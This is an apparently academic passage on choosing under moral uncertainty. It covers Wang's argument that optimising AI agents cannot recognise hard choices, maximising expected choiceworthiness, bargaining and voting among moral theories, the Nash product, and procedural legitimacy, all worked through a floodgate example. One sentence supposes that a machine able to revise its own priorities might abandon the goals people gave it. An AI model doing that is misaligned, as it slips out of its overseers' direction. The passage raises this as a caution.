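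### Can an optimiser recognise a hard choice?

Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that current AI agents cannot identify incommensurable options, because designers build them to find the best option. When an agent has several goals, such as safety and speed, designers use multi-objective optimisation. In scalarised optimisation, one of its two basic forms, they give each goal a weight and the agent picks the option with the best total. Geisslinger and colleagues' driverless-car planner works this way. Every option gets a number, so any two options are either ranked or tied.

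In Pareto optimisation, software discards every option that another option beats on one goal and at least matches on the rest, then lists the options that remain. Wang describes how researchers used this method for liver transplants. They simulated hundreds of allocation policies on American patient records and compared them by total deaths, regional differences in access and the distance livers had to travel. Policymakers could then choose among the remaining policies.

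Such a list doesn't answer Wang, because although it doesn't force the options onto one scale, it also doesn't identify the hard choices. If we treat sparing each group in the flood as a separate goal, all three of the engineer's options are undominated. They would still be undominated if the only harm from opening the south gate were one person's headache, although hardly anyone would then find the choice difficult. The list doesn't distinguish incommensurable options from equally good ones either. A shopper might be indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, and neither bundle dominates the other. The list is still useful when a person makes the final decision, as with the livers, but a system that has to act alone needs something more.

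Wang thinks three problems follow for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values:

- Blockage: if no exact exchange rate between fairness and efficiency is correct, developers cannot align a system by giving it one.
- Untrustworthiness: Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. We would be suspicious of someone who found that choice easy, and may feel the same about a machine.
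- Unreliability: developers often train systems on people's choices, but a person who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, or may have picked arbitrarily.

The third problem already affects the Moral Machine, where an arbitrary choice looked the same as a firm conviction. The second problem is less serious because a system could make good decisions without finding any of them hard. Wang himself points out that people have long accepted this in ordinary computer programs.

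His proposed remedy is an ensemble, a set of models that give the goals slightly different weights. The system ranks one option above another only if every model does, and it reports a hard choice when the models disagree. In the flood, suppose the models all assign 10 to a lost leg, but their values for a death range from 50 to 500. With 30 northerners at risk, the total is 300, so some models rank opening the east gate higher and others rank keeping it closed higher. A 31st northerner raises the total only to 310, so the models still disagree and the choice passes the small-improvement test. With 60 northerners, the total is 600 and every model ranks opening the gate higher.

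This is similar to Sen's method for rough comparisons. It also suggests that the problem is relying on a single set of weights, since each model in the ensemble is itself an optimiser. Wang has not tested the idea, and someone would still have to choose the range. The system would classify almost no choices as hard if the range were too narrow, and almost all of them if it were too wide.

A system that recognises a hard choice must still act. It could ask a person, but a car about to crash has no time for that. It could pick at random, which Wang thinks is sometimes inappropriate for weighty decisions. Or it could revise its own priorities, as he thinks Sartre's student could by deliberating. He knows of no technology that lets machines do this as people do, and a machine that could might abandon the goals people gave it. When the choice is about whom to harm, a lottery at least gives everyone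 a chance of being spared, and the person harmed may not care whether the machine deliberated first.

### Following the most credible theory

Now suppose the engineer knows all the facts and can rank every harm, but is unsure which moral theory is right. She is 60% confident that she should add up harms and 40% confident in minimax. With the original weights, the total harm is 300 if she leaves the gates closed, 100 if she opens the east gate and 1,000 if she opens the south gate. The worst harm to any one person is 10 with the gates closed, 100 with the east gate open and 0.001 with the south gate open.

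The simplest response is to follow the theory she finds most likely, which would mean opening the east gate. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that the answer then depends on how she divides up the theories. Suppose she realises that adding comes in two versions that differ only in how they treat future generations, and she is 30% confident in each. Minimax, at 40%, is now the theory she finds most likely, so under this rule she should open the south gate, even though she is still 60% confident that she should open the east gate.

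She could avoid this by choosing the option most likely to be right, whichever theories support it. But that rule, like the first, ignores how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues imagine that Susan can split some medicine between a human patient and a chimpanzee, and is evenly divided over whether the chimpanzee's welfare matters. Splitting it would be slightly wrong on either view, while each alternative would be permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other. Splitting it seems sensible, although Susan is certain that it is slightly wrong. Leaving the gates closed is a similar compromise in the flood, because it is second best on both theories.

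### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues recommend treating moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. A theory's choiceworthiness score for an option measures how strongly the theory supports it. We multiply each score by our confidence in the theory and add up the results:

EC(A) = P(T₁) × c₁(A) + P(T₂) × c₂(A) + … + P(Tₙ) × cₙ(A)

Here P(T₁) is our confidence in the first theory, and c₁(A) is the score it gives option A. We choose the option with the highest EC.

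One of their arguments is about Sophie, who thinks it would be wrong to eat a chicken if chickens are persons. She is unsure whether they are, and doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. It would be odd if she had to find out which kind of doubt she had before deciding what to eat.

The method requires all the theories to share a scale, and the choice of scale determines which gate the engineer opens. Minimax ranks options only by their worst individual harm, so multiplying all its figures by the same number doesn't change its ranking. The next table shows the expected badness of each option with three multipliers. The lowest figure in each column is best.

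| Option | Minimax figures as given | Minimax figures × 10 | Minimax figures × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the gates closed | 184 | 220 | 4,180 |
| Open the east gate | 100 | 460 | 40,060 |
| Open the south gate | 600 | 600 | 600 |

The engineer should open the east gate if the multiplier is below about 3.3, leave the gates closed if it is between 3.3 and 105, and open the south gate if it is above 105. The two theories' original figures aren't comparable, even though both count a death as 100, because one theory's figures are sums over as many as a million people, while the other's describe a single person. Someone who believes in minimax might think it gravely wrong to drown the easterner to save other people's legs, and the score of 100 doesn't measure how wrong they think it is.

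*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) discusses this problem and two others. Some moral views, such as the Ten Commandments, provide no scores. A theory with very high stakes can also outweigh all the others, even if it is almost certainly false. If the engineer gave 1% of her confidence to a theory that scored killing as a million units of badness, that theory would add 10,000 to the east gate's figure, far more than the other theories contribute in the first column. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) criticises the method for this reason and proposes alternatives that extreme theories cannot dominate.

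Makins suggests asking how much the decision-maker would want each option if a given theory were true. That one person's desires could then provide a common scale for comparing the theories. This seems reasonable for private choices, but it is less attractive in the flood case, where the easterner's life would depend on how strongly the engineer would want each option.

Another approach is to put every theory on the same scale, scoring the best option 0 and the worst 1 under each. The expected badness is then about 0.17 for closed gates, 0.4 for the east gate and 0.6 for the south gate, so the engineer leaves the gates closed. But if the south gate rusts shut, only two options remain, and under each theory one scores 0 and the other 1. The east gate still has an expected badness of 0.4, but closed gates now have 0.6, so she should open the east gate. Losing an option she was not going to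 choose has changed her decision, as sometimes happens under partial aggregation.

### Bargaining and voting among theories

Bargaining can avoid the need for a common scale. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, imagines agents who each represent one theory and control a share of a person's resources in proportion to her confidence in that theory. The right choice is the one the agents would agree on. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt develop a mathematical version.

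The engineer cannot divide a gate between two agents, so suppose that a draw decides if they fail to agree. The agent for adding then has a 60% chance of opening the east gate, and the agent for minimax has a 40% chance of opening the south gate. For the agent for adding, the draw has an average total harm of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 460, worse than the 300 from leaving the gates closed. For the agent for minimax, the draw has an average worst harm of about 60, worse than the 10 from leaving them closed. Both would therefore agree to leave the gates closed. Multiplying all of one theory's figures by the same positive number would not change this, because each agent uses only its own theory's figures.

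The agreement depends on what happens if talks fail. If the engineer were 90% confident in adding, the draw's average total would be 190, and the agent for adding would refuse to leave the gates closed. If the more credible theory won whenever talks failed, that agent would have no reason to negotiate.

A decision-maker could also treat the theories as voters. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) recommends giving each theory influence in proportion to its credibility, however large the values it assigns to the options. With only two theories, however, the more credible one always wins a majority vote, so minimax, with 40% of the votes, would have no effect on the outcome. Kenneth Arrow proved that even a more elaborate voting system must let a single voter decide everything if it involves no chance, respects unanimous preferences and never lets a third option affect the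 ranking of two others.

### Which compromise do people prefer?

A similar problem arises when groups of people want different things. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested two ways of combining their interests. Let u₁ be the benefit a proposal brings to each member of the first group and b₁ that group's share of the population. The utilitarian sum favours the proposal with the highest value of:

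b₁u₁ + b₂u₂ + … + bₙuₙ

The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, favours the highest value of:

u₁^b₁ × u₂^b₂ × … × uₙ^bₙ

Participants chose the "best compromise" among three proposals they imagined a health department was considering. The proposals would reduce waiting times, travel times or costs, or lengthen people's lives. In one example, three groups of 33 people would save different amounts on an average medical visit. Because the groups are the same size, we can leave out their shares.

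| Proposal | Savings for the three groups | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51, $1, $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1, $101, $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51, $51, $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours the second proposal and the product favours the third, because multiplying penalises a proposal that leaves any group with very little.

The researchers recruited 102 American adults for each of four conditions. One group saw only text. The others also saw a chart whose areas represented the sums, a chart whose volumes represented the products, or both. When the two rules disagreed, between 67% and 76% of answers from people with charts matched the product, and 11% to 18% matched the sum. Without charts, 54% of answers matched the product and 17% matched the sum. Participants also preferred proposals based on the product to those based on maximin or on a sum with a penalty for inequality.

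The preference held whichever chart people saw, so the charts probably don't fully explain it. The result is less reliable for people who saw no chart. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42% of their answers matched it, barely more than chance, so many may have struggled with the numbers. The word "compromise" may also have encouraged participants to look for a proposal that gave every group something. The study was about sharing benefits, and people might answer differently about harms.

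Moore and colleagues call the product contractualist because it models an agreement. But it differs from Scanlon's contractualism, in which each person's objection is considered separately. Maximising the product is equivalent to maximising the sum of the logarithms of the benefits, which counts gains more for people who receive less, much as a prioritarian does. Enough small losses can therefore outweigh a large one. If everyone has the same weight, reducing 69 people's benefits from 100 to 99 lowers the product slightly more than reducing one person's from 100 to 50. So participants who preferred the product to the sum were not necessarily rejecting full aggregation.

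### Deciding without settling the theory

A decision-maker can often make progress without choosing a theory. She can first discard any option that is worse than another for some people and better for nobody. Suppose a fourth gate would cause the same million headaches as the south gate and also break one southerner's arm. The engineer can reject it whether she adds up harms, follows minimax or accepts partial aggregation. This step is uncontroversial, but it eliminates none of her original three options, because each is better for somebody.

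She can then do a sensitivity analysis by varying the weights to see whether the choice changes. If she adds up harms and changes one weight at a time, the east gate remains best as long as the weight of a death is below 300 and the weight of a headache is above 0.0001. She doesn't need to decide whether a death is 10 or 20 times as bad as a lost leg. In the liver study, policymakers could similarly vary the distance penalty in a rule that ranks patients by medical urgency minus that penalty.

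The engineer can vary her confidence in the theories too. If each theory's scores run from 0 to 1, leaving all the gates closed is best whenever her confidence in adding is between about 11% and 80%, so she has little reason to worry about whether it should be 60% or 70%. The scale matters much more, since changing the multiplier on minimax could lead her to choose any of the three options. She can use a sensitivity analysis to find out which disagreements affect the decision, but it won't settle the choice if the best option changes within the range of reasonable weights.

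### Using a procedure that people can accept

If reasonable people still disagree, they may be able to agree on how to decide. A region could consult the people who live behind each floodgate and adopt a flood plan before the rain comes. It could also publish how it weighs the harms, hear appeals and promise compensation to anyone the plan harms.

This approach is especially appealing in health policy. The public pays for a health service and depends on it, and nobody can prove that the service's weights are exactly right. A patient who is refused treatment may still accept the decision if she can see the reasons for it and had a fair chance to challenge the rule. Doctors are also less likely to evade a rule they consider reasonable. Kneer and Viehoff's survey suggests that a service which simply added up benefits would struggle to keep public support.

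Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues make a similar proposal for AI systems in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They think that instead of adding up people's preferences, developers should align each system with standards that suit its social role and that everyone with a stake in it has negotiated and agreed on. Wang replies that such standards can also lead to hard choices. For instance, people might agree that a hospital's software should be fair and efficient but disagree about how much of one to give up for the other.

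A more basic objection is that public acceptance does not make a policy right. Most participants in the kidney study would have given the organ to the patient without a harmful habit, but a popular rule requiring this could still be unjust to the other patient. Voting can also produce very bad results when most voters have little at stake. In the flood, a million southerners could vote against opening the south gate to avoid their headaches, leaving the engineer to choose between a death and thirty lost legs.

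Defenders of public acceptability can reply that their view explains who has the authority to decide, not which decision is right. A court can have the authority to try someone even if the trial is fair and still convicts an innocent person. But this reply works only if the procedure is fair to the people who stand to lose most. The easterner needs more than one vote among a million. He should be able to present his case and hear why the region would open a gate that might drown him, and the region should be willing to change its plan if it has no good answer.
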